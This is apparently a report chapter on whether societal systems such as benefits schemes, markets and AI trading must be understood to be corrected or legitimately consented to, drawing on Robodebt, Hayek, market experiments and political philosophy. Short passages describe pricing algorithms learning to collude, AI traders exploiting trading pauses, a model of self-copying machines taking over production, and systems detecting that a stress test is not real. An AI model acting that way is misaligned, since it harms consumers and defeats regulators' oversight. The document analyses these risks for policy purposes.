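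The Navy's later experience supports the weaker claim that correction is less reliable without understanding. In the nineteenth century it replaced lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Nobody knew what in the juice prevented scurvy, so the Navy didn't realize the change was dangerous, and the disease came back on polar expeditions.

Trial and error can also take a long time. If an agency's model has three settings with ten possible values each, there are 1,000 combinations, and testing one a month could take 83 years. If each setting has its own measure of success, the agency can test the settings separately in at most 30 trials. If it already knows which setting is wrong, it needs at most ten.

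Two other methods don't require a diagnosis. An agency can restore the previous version of a faulty model, which works like the button that turns the switch off from either position. It can also replace whoever runs the system. Voters do this when they remove a government whose policies they couldn't explain. The philosopher Karl Popper thought the ability to remove bad rulers without bloodshed was the main point of democracy. Replacement works only if an alternative exists, and a new contractor that trains its model on the same records may reproduce the fault.

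### What these methods need instead

The first requirement is an error signal that people have reason to trust. A thermostat next to a radiator will leave the rest of the room cold because it measures only the warm air nearby. In the agency with the falling backlog, trial and error would have kept any changes that shortened the queue, even if they did so by refusing more people. The signal is least trustworthy when the system being judged also produces it, for instance if the AI that decides claims also estimates how many of its decisions were wrong.

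The change must also be reversible. Restoring an old model takes minutes if someone has kept a copy, but it won't return the home of a claimant who was evicted in the meantime. If the old procedure depended on experienced caseworkers who have since retired, the agency can't go back to it.

Trial and error also requires repetition. An agency that decides thousands of claims a week can compare two versions of a rule within that week, while a central bank may face only one serious banking crisis in a generation. The mistakes must also be survivable. Lind could still try lemons if cider or vinegar failed to cure scurvy, but a country can't learn how to prevent nuclear war by trial and error.

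Prices sometimes meet all these four conditions and can correct shortages that nobody has diagnosed. Many other parts of society meet them only partly. Someone who knows why a system behaves as it does can find faults that the signal misses and rule out a disastrous change without trying it. So the fewer of the conditions a system meets, the more it needs people who understand it.

### Robodebt, a fault that was easy to understand

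People may understand a fault and still not correct it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a particularly clear case because its central method, income averaging, was simple arithmetic that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. The scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015.

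The benefit from the earlier examples, which pays 400 a month minus half of any earnings above 200, shows what could go wrong. Suppose a student earns 2,000 a month for the first half of the tax year and claims nothing. In the second half she studies, earns nothing, and correctly receives 400 a month, or 2,400 in total. The tax office's records show an annual income of 12,000, which averages 1,000 a month. At that level the benefit is zero, so the agency concludes that she was never entitled to it and demands all 2,400 back. She owes nothing. (These figures are invented, and Australia assessed earnings by the fortnight, but the error is the same.)

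Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits have earnings that vary during the year. Averaging is especially inaccurate for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

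Government lawyers had already advised in late 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the agency that now runs benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that it continued until 2019 despite several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but the department could still send demands based on averaging to other people.

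The scheme had raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people by the time it stopped in November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government took more than 750 million from 381,000 people. A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and in 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of 1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. The royal commission reported in July 2023, and the government accepted all 56 of its recommendations at least in principle. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million in compensation.

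Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface by the commissioner, Catherine Holmes. She wrote that she had expected to find out how "such a patently unreliable methodology" could become part of a government scheme, but was more startled by the many other ways in which it had failed the public. A separate inquiry later found that a former head of the department had misrepresented legal advice and delayed telling the minister that averaging was unlawful.

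People had therefore detected and diagnosed the fault within the scheme's first years. It was also obvious that the government could fix it by using actual earnings for each fortnight instead of averages. The government failed to carry out this change because those with the power to stop the scheme had promised savings from it, and the people who understood the problem couldn't stop it themselves.

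Some of the ministers may not have understood averaging themselves, but an adviser could have explained it in ten minutes with one student's payslips. The scheme was therefore legible to them, and they either didn't ask for an explanation or didn't act on it.

Because averaging was simple, lawyers could eventually show that the method itself was unlawful and challenge every debt that rested on it. If a neural network had estimated past earnings from hundreds of features, claimants could still have disproved individual debts with payslips. But showing that the whole scheme was wrong would probably have required a large sample of cases, and the government could have promised to retrain the model.

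### The version of the claim that survives

People can sometimes correct a system without understanding it. Scurvy was treated before its cause was known, and a faulty system can be rolled back or replaced without a diagnosis. Understanding doesn't guarantee correction either, as Robodebt shows. But when a fault doesn't show up in signals that people have reason to trust, or when they can't safely try out a remedy, they can't reliably correct it unless someone understands the relevant part of the system and can either change it or persuade those who can.

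Suppose a government makes a mistake when it changes the formula for future pensions, and the mistake will become visible only in thirty years, when the first people affected retire. By then, those who saved too little can't start again. The government can't test the change through repeated trials either, so it has to rely on people who can explain what the formula would do if wages, lifespans or birth rates changed.

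That somebody might be an AI. But if it recommends a change that no actuary can confirm with her own calculation, the government can only accept or reject the advice, like the central bank official with her system. If the advice is wrong, the government won't find out before the pensions are due.

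## Markets and other systems that correct themselves without being understood

Markets and some old customs are the strongest counterexamples to the demand that societal systems be legible. They can work well even though nobody understands them as a whole, because they go through so many small corrections. A baker who charges too much for bread may find out the same afternoon, whereas a mistake in a pension formula can stay hidden for thirty years.

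### How a price can replace an explanation

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can use facts that no single person has. A shipper knows which boats will sail half empty next week, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Hayek thought much of this knowledge could never reach a central planner, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality.

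Hayek's main example was tin. Suppose that somewhere in the world, somebody finds a new use for tin or a source of supply disappears. Tin becomes more expensive, and the people who use it use less. They don't need to know which happened, or where, because they should do the same in either case.

Suppose a food company puts one cent's worth of tin on each can. When the price of tin doubles, the company switches to a plastic lining that costs 1.5 cents. A maker of medical equipment needs tin solder and has no substitute, so it pays the higher price and buys as much as before. The remaining tin therefore goes to the users who would find it hardest to replace. The extra demand for plastic may raise its price too, and other companies then use less plastic without knowing that the price of tin rose.

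Each buyer knows her own business and the price of tin, which reflects everything that has changed elsewhere but gives none of the reasons. The market is therefore very legible to a food company deciding whether to use less tin, but hardly legible to one trying to find out why tin is scarce.

Hayek called it a marvel that tens of thousands of people would use less tin when perhaps only a handful knew why it was scarce. He didn't claim that they would adjust perfectly. He wrote that people had "stumbled upon" the price system "without understanding it", rather than designing it.

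Prices reflect only what people are willing and able to pay for. If a tin mine poisons a river and the people downstream can't make the mine pay, tin will be too cheap, however many people trade it. Somebody then has to notice the dead fish, trace them to the mine and get the law changed.

### Traders who bid at random

Hayek's buyers understood at least their own businesses, but the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found that a market can work even with traders who understand almost nothing.

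In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) describes a course on trading programs that he began teaching after the 1987 stock market crash. In one classroom market, six buyers and six sellers traded an imaginary good. Each seller had a private cost for every unit, and each buyer had a private value. They used a double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can name asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Economic theory predicted a price between 82 and 86 dollars, where supply equals demand. The students' prices soon settled near that range, although none of the students knew the prediction.

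Gode and Sunder then filled the market with 12 copies of a program whose strategy was one line of code. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value, so none of them traded at a loss. The programs had no memory and didn't maximise anything. They achieved about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

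*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared human traders with two kinds of random trading program, one barred from making losses and one free to make them. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the results for five markets as percentages of the largest possible gain.

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
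|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

A smaller market helps show why random bids do so well. Two buyers value the good at 100 and 70, and two sellers have costs of 40 and 80. The best result is a single trade between the 100 buyer and the 40 seller, for a gain of 60. If the 100 buyer instead trades with the 80 seller, and the 70 buyer with the 40 seller, the gains are 20 and 30. The total of 50 is 83 percent of the maximum, and it is the worst possible result as long as everyone keeps bidding and refuses to trade at a loss. In their own simple model, Gode and Sunder calculated a worst case of about 80 percent.

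The computer scientist Dave Cliff objected that efficient trading doesn't guarantee the right price. In *Zero is Not Enough*, he and Bruten showed that the average price among random traders can be far from the theoretical one when supply and demand are asymmetric. For example, if ten sellers each have a cost of 50 and five buyers each value the good at 150, competition among the sellers should push the price down to 50. But random sellers never undercut each other on purpose, so trades happen anywhere between 50 and 150. The market is still perfectly efficient, because all five buyers get the good, but the sellers keep gains that competition would have given to the buyers.

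According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder missed this because supply and demand in their five markets happened to make the random prices centre on the theoretical price. Cliff's programs, which adjusted their profit margins after each bid or trade, divided the gains much closer to the way theory predicts. People don't always reach the theoretical price either. In an early experiment where all sellers had the same cost, prices settled above it.

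Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that the random traders' prices converge at all. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. They also dispute Gode and Sunder's description of the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it can't stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because it has no access to that value. So the ban is part of how the traders behave rather than a rule of the market.

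This objection seems right, but it limits the result rather than refuting it. The traders did not need to understand the market, but they did need suitable rules and accurate information about their own costs or values. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the original result and finds that it depends crucially on a subtle assumption about how the auction works that other researchers had missed.

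More intelligence can even make a market worse. The program that won a 1990 trading tournament waited until a bid and an asking price were close, then took the deal. This strategy depends on other traders to negotiate. When researchers let successful programs become more common, markets in which most traders used the strategy were inefficient.

### Customs that nobody can explain

Some technologies also seem to have improved without anyone understanding them. Bitter cassava, a staple root in the tropics, contains substances that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but not chronic poisoning, which can take years to appear.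 A woman who skipped the slow steps would therefore save a lot of work and see no harm.

Henrich concludes that people did better by copying the whole procedure for preparing cassava than by dropping the steps they saw no reason for. Portuguese traders brought cassava to Africa without the procedure, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent. But nobody observed how the procedure developed, so we don't know how much its inventors understood or how many people fell ill in the process. Useless customs can also last, as bloodletting did among European doctors for some two thousand years.

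Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019). Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to turn, while an off-centre weight can give it an initial push. The participants were arranged in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, then passed their last two designs, with their speeds, to the next person in the chain.

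The wheels became faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two new wheels would be faster. In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, but this didn't speed up progress. Most theories covered only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory tended to explore fewer designs and understand the other effect less well.

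François Osiurak and colleagues partly replicated the experiment in *Technical Reasoning Is Important for Cumulative Technological Culture* (2021), but found that people's understanding did improve along with the wheels. The task was also unusually well suited to improvement without understanding, because participants learned the exact speed of each design within a minute and a bad wheel did them no harm. A family that leaves out a step in preparing cassava doesn't get such quick, exact feedback, and the mistake can harm them.

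### A five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, a safeguard worked during a market crash that nobody could explain at the time. Shortly after 2:30 p.m., an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company's program sold them in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. By 2:45, the futures had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes.

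The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. Almost five months later, American regulators published an explanation that gave the company's sale a central role, but the exchange replied that the sale had made up less than 9 percent of trading at the time. In 2015, prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he didn't intend to carry out. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists still disagree about how much the orders contributed to the crash.

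The pause applied only to the futures. Trading in many individual shares remained chaotic until about three o'clock, with some shares selling for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. We can't know how far the futures would have fallen without the pause.

The software did not need a diagnosis, but it depended on engineers having foreseen that falling prices could trigger automatic sales, which would push prices down further. They programmed it to pause when the next orders in line would move the price too far. The pause also depended on people who had some idea what American companies were worth and were willing to buy once they had a moment to look. If the price had fallen because a war had started, it would probably have kept falling after the five-second pause, as it should have.

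### The conditions, and how the 2008 crisis broke them

Trial and error requires a trustworthy signal, which in a market is profit or loss. A food company that wastes tin pays for the waste. Before 2008, many American mortgage lenders sold their loans soon after making them, so their income depended much more on how many loans they made than on whether borrowers repaid. Banks turned the loans into securities and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by the US Congress, reported in 2011 that one agency, Moody's, had downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

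The trials also have to be independent. If one village tries a quicker way to prepare cassava and people fall ill, other villages still have the old method. Mortgage securities were supposed to be safe for a similar reason, since defaults in one region needn't affect another. Suppose a security loses money only if five pools of mortgages all fail, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the pools are independent, the chance of a loss is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. If a national fall in house prices makes them all fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. Banks and investors relied on similar models, which underestimated how closely the pools were linked.

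A market easily survives the failure of a bakery, because the bakery's customers go elsewhere and other bakers learn from its mistakes. Bank failures were harder to survive in the 2008 financial crisis. According to the commission, some investment banks had 40 dollars in assets for each dollar of their own capital, so a fall of less than 3 percent in the value of those assets could ruin them. Banks also owed each other a great deal. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, governments rescued other firms because they feared what another failure would do. As a result, many badly run firms survived that the market would normally have removed.

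Someone has to understand a system's rules, even if nobody can predict its results. Anyone can learn the rules of a double auction in a few minutes. But some securities before the 2008 financial crisis were made of pieces of other securities, which were made of pieces of mortgage pools. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated in 2009 that an investor would have had to read more than a billion pages to get through all the documents behind one of the most complicated kinds.

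Some economists put more of the blame on government policies that encouraged risky lending, or on banks' expectation that the state would rescue them. If they are right, the cause was outside the market, but the feedback to lenders was still wrong. Either way, everyday trading didn't correct the problem until it had become a crisis.

### When nobody can read the prices

Brunnermeier expects AI to weaken markets in a different way. People often infer the information behind a price, which requires knowing roughly how other traders turn information into bids. If models that nobody can interpret do much of the trading, people can no longer extract this information, even though the price may still contain it. The problem gets worse when many such models react to each other.

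If a bond that will pay either 100 or nothing sells for 95, and traders care only about repayment, they must think the chance of default is about 5 percent, ignoring interest. But if half of the fall from 100 came from programs reacting to each other's sales, the traders' estimate would be about 2.5 percent. An observer who can't tell how much of the fall came from such reactions can't work out the traders' estimate from the price.

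Hayek's tin buyers never had to take this step, because they needed the price to reflect scarcity but didn't need to know why it had changed. So unreadable prices would at first mostly harm people who use prices as evidence, such as investors and central banks. The food company might also have trouble deciding whether to build a factory for plastic linings, because it would want to know whether tin was likely to stay expensive.

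The harm could then spread to the prices themselves. Brunnermeier argues that people will bet against a price movement only if they think they understand it. If they don't, they will be slower to buy in a crash, and some will leave the market. Mistaken prices would last longer, and even people who only want to buy tin would act on them.

AI systems may also buy things on people's behalf. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) discuss what happens if these systems' choices differ slightly from what their users want. In a large market, prices still reflect people's wants as long as the errors are independent and average out to zero. Prices may no longer reflect those wants if the systems all favour the same seller or somebody manipulates them. Hadfield and Koh also describe an extreme model by Ely and Szentes in which some machines tend to copy themselves, and buyers can't reliably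 distinguish them from machines that work properly. The self-copying machines take over production, and human consumption falls to zero while the market keeps operating.

Brunnermeier accepts that trading pauses, or circuit breakers, have helped contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening and start buying. But he thinks this protection would be partly an illusion if people still couldn't understand the AI traders after a pause. These traders could also exploit the rule by triggering a pause to lock out their rivals, or by preparing for the moment when trading resumes. Traders who expect a pause may hurry to sell before it starts, which makes it more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

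Switching off AI trading might do more damage. A bank that has bought shares and is halfway through selling futures to protect itself would be left exposed. AI traders would also be supplying most of the bids and offers, and people couldn't replace them at short notice. Brunnermeier therefore suggests separate markets for slow human trading and fast AI trading, so that people can continue to trade if the AI market fails. This would make both markets less efficient in normal times, but it would give human traders regular practice.

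Brunnermeier acknowledges that AI might also make flash crashes easier to understand. An experiment like Sunder's could test part of his argument about prices. Researchers could give some traders private information about what an asset will pay, then ask observers to infer that information from the prices. If the observers do much worse when AI systems replace the human traders, and don't improve with practice, prices have become harder to read.

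### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Feedback can also work very well for the traders and badly for everyone else. Hadfield and Koh review research on pricing algorithms, including simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which independent algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Further evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues used sudden changes in pricing patterns to infer which stations had adopted it. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

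Dou, Goldstein and Ji found something similar in simulated financial markets. In one version, the algorithms learned strategies that punish aggressive trading. In the other, an algorithm that traded aggressively and lost money because of a random price movement rarely tried again. If all the algorithms learn to trade cautiously in this way, each makes more money than it would under real competition, without having to detect or punish aggressive trading.

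This is a problem for competition law, which often relies on evidence that firms communicated or agreed. Brunnermeier suggests that regulators could instead hold firms liable for the outcome, or require them to prove that they didn't collude. He also proposes auctions at random times and less detailed public data, which would make it harder for algorithms to detect which of them had stopped colluding. Forcing algorithms to experiment more might also help, since Abada and Lambin found that this brings prices closer to the competitive level.

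The petrol study shows that overseers may be able to detect collusion without inspecting the algorithms, if they can compare markets where firms use them with markets where firms don't. This gets harder once every firm uses them, because no competitive market is left for comparison.

### Protection that doesn't require explanations

Besides collateral, Rajan lists capital and margins among the protections that work without an explanation. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. A margin is a deposit against possible losses on a trade. If a trader buys futures worth 100 with a margin of 8 and the price falls to 95, the exchange can demand another 5. If she doesn't pay, it sells her futures while 3 of her deposit is left. The exchange doesn't ask why she bought them, and it can treat an AI system the same way.

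Rajan relies partly on diversity among traders as a safeguard against AI systems that know more than anyone else. He also asks whether AI systems might keep buying when people panic.

Rajan thinks the greatest danger may be that AI systems all do the same thing, and he mentions portfolio insurance, a strategy that many large funds used in 1987. To limit their losses, these funds sold stock index futures whenever share prices fell. On 19 October 1987 a fall in prices led to such sales, which pushed prices down further and led to more sales. The Dow Jones share index lost 22.6 percent that day. Anyone at these funds could have explained the strategy, so a market can crash even when its traders' strategies are easy to understand. But most people in the market didn't know how much the funds would try to sell at once.

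Margins have the same weakness. They protect the exchange from one trader's losses, but if prices fall sharply, many traders have to sell at once to meet margin calls, and prices fall further. Like collateral, a margin deposit based on past price movements may also be too small for a market where the traders are AI systems.

Diversity is hard to verify too. Twenty firms may appear to have different trading systems that all rely on the same underlying model, and their trades might look quite different in calm times. Brunnermeier wants stress tests to account for the mix of AI traders in the market. A regulator could present the same hypothetical crisis to every large firm's system and add up how much they would all try to sell. This wouldn't require anyone to explain individual trades, but the result would be worth little if the systems could detect that the crisis wasn't real.

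## Consent to systems that citizens cannot understand

Imagine a benefits agency that finds and corrects all its mistakes within a day, although nobody outside it can understand how it decides. Its claimants would have little to complain about as far as correction is concerned, but many people would still object to the agency having this kind of power over them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

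1. People who exercise power must be able to justify it to those subject to it.
2. A justification consists of reasons that those people can assess.
3. A system that people can't understand gives them no reasons they can assess.
4. Power exercised through such a system is therefore illegitimate, and people haven't meaningfully consented to it.

The third premise is the weakest. People can have good reasons to accept a system without knowing how it works, as patients do when they take a medicine whose mechanism is unknown. But they need to know something about it, such as what it is for. How much of the argument holds depends on what people have to understand to consent.

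The conclusion also combines two complaints, one about legitimacy and one about authority. Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that a state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them, and has authority if those commands can create duties. In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, Buchanan (2002) argues that legitimacy is more important for judging political power. Neither is the same as consent, and hardly anyone has ever agreed to live under their government. David Hume compared the citizen to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who can accept the captain's rule or jump into the sea. Most of the writers below therefore ask whether a government could justify its power to its citizens, or whether citizens have collectively authorised it.

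### Publicity, public reason and King Rex

Publicity is the requirement that people subject to public power be able to see and understand its principles and workings. Immanuel Kant gave an early test for it in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it couldn't openly state the principle behind it. An agency's plan to refuse the claimants least likely to appeal would fail this test, because the agency has to keep the plan secret to stop those claimants from appealing.

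Kant pointed out that passing the publicity test doesn't make an action right, since a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. The test is also better at detecting secrecy than incomprehensibility. An agency that publishes all the parameters of a neural network has hidden nothing, but neither the agency nor anyone else may be able to state the principle on which the network refuses people.

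John Rawls made publicity part of his theory of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles for their society on the understanding that everyone would know them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that political power is legitimate only when exercised under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. Public reason means giving reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Brinkmann (2023) explains in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that Rawls's publicity includes common knowledge, so everyone must know that these reasons are acceptable and that everyone else knows this.

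Rawls wanted public reason to limit appeals to expertise too. He thought citizens should settle basic constitutional questions using widely accepted facts rather than disputed economic theories. Most decisions in societal systems are less fundamental, so his rule wouldn't stop a regulator from using difficult economics to set an electricity tariff.

In 1987 Jeremy Waldron described a central liberal idea, that society must in principle be able to account for its arrangements "at the tribunal of each person's understanding". The words "in principle" make this less demanding than it sounds, because they require only that an explanation be possible, not that every citizen has heard and followed it.

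The legal philosopher Lon Fuller worked out what this might require of law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he told the story of King Rex, who set out to reform his country's legal system. He first decided every case himself, but his decisions followed no pattern. He then wrote a code and kept it secret. When his subjects complained, he offered to give his reasons once a year, after he had decided the cases, which was too late for anyone to act on them. Next he published a code that neither citizens nor lawyers could understand. A clearer version contradicted itself, and another demanded the impossible, such as appearing within ten seconds of a summons. Rex then amended the code so often that nobody could keep up with it. When he stopped amending it, his judgments had nothing to do with it.

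Fuller drew eight demands from these failures. Laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and stable, and officials should actually apply them. He thought a country that completely fails to meet any one of these demands has no legal system. People have reason to obey rules because the government has committed to judging them by those rules, but they can't keep their side of this arrangement if they can't tell what the rules are.

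The agency that refused the cleaner because of her holiday pay would do well on some of these demands. Its model treats identical files identically, and officials follow its results. But nobody can read the model the way they could read a written rule, and if the agency retrains it every month, a claimant who learns in March how it treats holiday pay can't rely on that knowledge in April.

H. L. A. Hart objected that Fuller's eight demands only make law effective, and that a poisoner also has principles for poisoning well. A government could meet all eight demands and still be cruel. The demands also fit other systems less well than they fit laws that tell people what to do. A household doesn't have to obey the software that balances the grid, so it can't break a rule by failing to understand that software.

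### Who is owed an explanation, and of what

Recent philosophers have used these ideas to argue for moral duties to explain decisions made with algorithms. Such duties would hold even where European law gives people no right to an explanation.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) opens with Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute a man who never learns the charge. Her real-world example is a teacher-rating system that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers whom the city fired couldn't find anyone to explain why.

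Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life under them, and challenging mistakes or unfair treatment. The interest is strong enough to support a right when some people in an institution have power over others who can't reasonably avoid it. This condition applies to a claimant who needs money for rent, but not to someone choosing between two music apps.

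To have a say or challenge a decision, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they instead need to know what generally leads to a better outcome, such as whether paying off a loan tends to improve a credit score.

Evidence that something has gone wrong may not be enough for people to identify the problem. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on the personality test, the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and wouldn't know what was wrong with the test unless the employer had to explain why it used the test.

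Explanations cost money, and an accurate one may be too complicated for the person who needs it. Vredenburgh's answer is that institutions owe people a general explanation of the rules, not the code, and free access to experts who can interpret it. Caseworkers used to fill this role in Indiana's welfare system. After the state automated the system, people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had anyone to call to find out which document was missing.

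A simple account of a complex model may also be wrong, and could give people the illusion that they understand the model. Vredenburgh accepts that institutions sometimes have to give up an opaque procedure, particularly when the stakes are high and the procedure distributes harms or things people are entitled to. Procedures for allocating welfare benefits seem to meet both conditions.

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who govern with algorithms owe explanations mainly to the political community, not only to the person each decision concerns. He asks whether they use their power for good ends and in the right way, and whether they have the right to use it. Good ends aren't enough for him, because people who live under a wise dictator still aren't the dictator's equals and don't control their shared life. Citizens must be able to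 find out whether their rulers follow proper procedures and have been authorised to rule.

One of Lazar's examples is a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, tells only them, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up a piece of litter. Even if the stranger is a constable, the other person has no way to know, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

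He compares authorising a government to giving consent. In both cases, people permit something that would otherwise be wrong, so they need to know what they are permitting. They also need to know whether the permission is still in force, since they may want to withdraw it.

Vredenburgh and Lazar would both criticise an agency that hides its rules, but for different reasons. Suppose the agency uses a secret method that the legislature never approved, and correctly refuses a claimant. On Lazar's account, the claimant may have no complaint of her own, because she wasn't entitled to the money, but everyone else in the country does, because the agency used public power without permission.

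Lazar thinks a reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules the agency applied, what data it used, whether it treated similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the decision, and who was responsible. He doesn't think citizens need to know how a neural network works internally. The agency must be able to explain any decision when asked, but it needn't explain every decision in advance. If publishing the details would help people cheat, it can explain them to elected representatives in private.

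He also argues that relying on an opaque system makes a community less self-governing. Someone who follows an astrologer's advice all her life may do well by luck, but she has less control over her life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are good. This seems right about an astrologer whose success is an accident, but it is less clear about an adviser with a long record that independent people have checked, because a person can understand her choice to follow such an adviser.

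Neither theory settles which explanations people have to accept. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank that refuses a loan and defends its scoring system by citing its past success, the science behind its psychological test, or divine providence. The customer might reject any of these. If only the bank's standards count, accountability becomes a formality, but if only the customer's count, one person with unusual views can block even an accurate and fair system. Binns proposes that the bank should defend its system by standards that all reasonable people could accept, which excludes divine providence even if the bank is right about it.

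Public reason would settle some disputes about algorithms easily. If landlords used to reject tenants for their religion, a scoring system that learned from their decisions may do the same, and the landlords can't defend it on grounds that everyone could accept. Other disputes would remain because reasonable people disagree about which correlations are fair to use. They disagree about whether an insurer may set prices by sex if women are safer drivers on average but their sex isn't the cause, and they would probably also disagree about refusing someone benefits because of a similar correlation. Binns expects disagreement about the shared principles to continue, so his proposal helps more with identifying bad justifications than with agreeing on good ones.

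Binns observes that a system's goals can matter more than its mechanism. People may learn more from knowing whether a search engine favours popular or new results than from knowing exactly how it ranks them. But he suggests that if an organisation can say only that a neural network produced a decision, its justification may fail by default.

Gilad Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes opacity as a defect of legitimacy however accurate the system is. This sounds like Lazar's position, but Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. He claims that people who receive no reasons they can follow won't form this belief, even if the decisions are right. His earlier paper, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), argues that opacity probably threatens both this belief and legitimacy in the moral sense.

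Abiri's remedy is also less demanding than his diagnosis may suggest. Where an agency can't explain each decision, he would accept stable published principles about what the system will and won't do, short letters giving reasons for important decisions, and a reliable way to have a decision reconsidered.

### What patients and voters understand

People regularly consent to things they can't explain. Few would deny that patients who took modafinil consented to it, even though nobody knew how it worked. An opponent of explanations could add that patients are right to choose an unexplained treatment over an explained one that works less well.

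Lazar replies that medicine has three features that government often lacks. Trials can show whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he would commit another crime, nobody can find out what he would have done if released. Researchers can roughly estimate the program's average accuracy by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, so the difference from medicine is smaller than Lazar suggests. But a defendant still has much less reason than a patient to assume that the institution is acting in his interest.

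Monetary policy is closer to the systems in this report. Most voters couldn't explain how a higher interest rate reduces inflation, and economists disagree about the details. In Britain, though, the government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 percent. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter. A voter who knows no economics can compare the inflation rate with the target, read the letter and vote for a party that wants a different target.

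The philosopher Onora O'Neill has explained why this kind of knowledge may be enough. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), she argued that nobody can consent to every detail of a treatment, because any description leaves something out. Consent can protect patients from deception and coercion if they control how much they learn and what doctors do to them, and this doesn't require medical training. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, she argued that people need evidence they can understand and check that an institution is honest, competent and reliable, and that giving the public large amounts of information doesn't create trust.

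This suggests that people must at least be able to find out what a system is for, what they could lose, who answers for its errors, and how to refuse or appeal.

| What people need to know | A medicine | Interest rates | An opaque benefit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To keep the patient awake | To keep inflation near 2 percent | To pay the people whom the law entitles |
| Stakes | The side effects and how common they are | Mortgage costs, prices and jobs | How often the agency wrongly refuses people, and whom |
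| Who answers for errors | The doctor, the manufacturer and the drug agency | The Bank's governor, and the government that sets the target | The ministry, if it can't pass the blame to a contractor |
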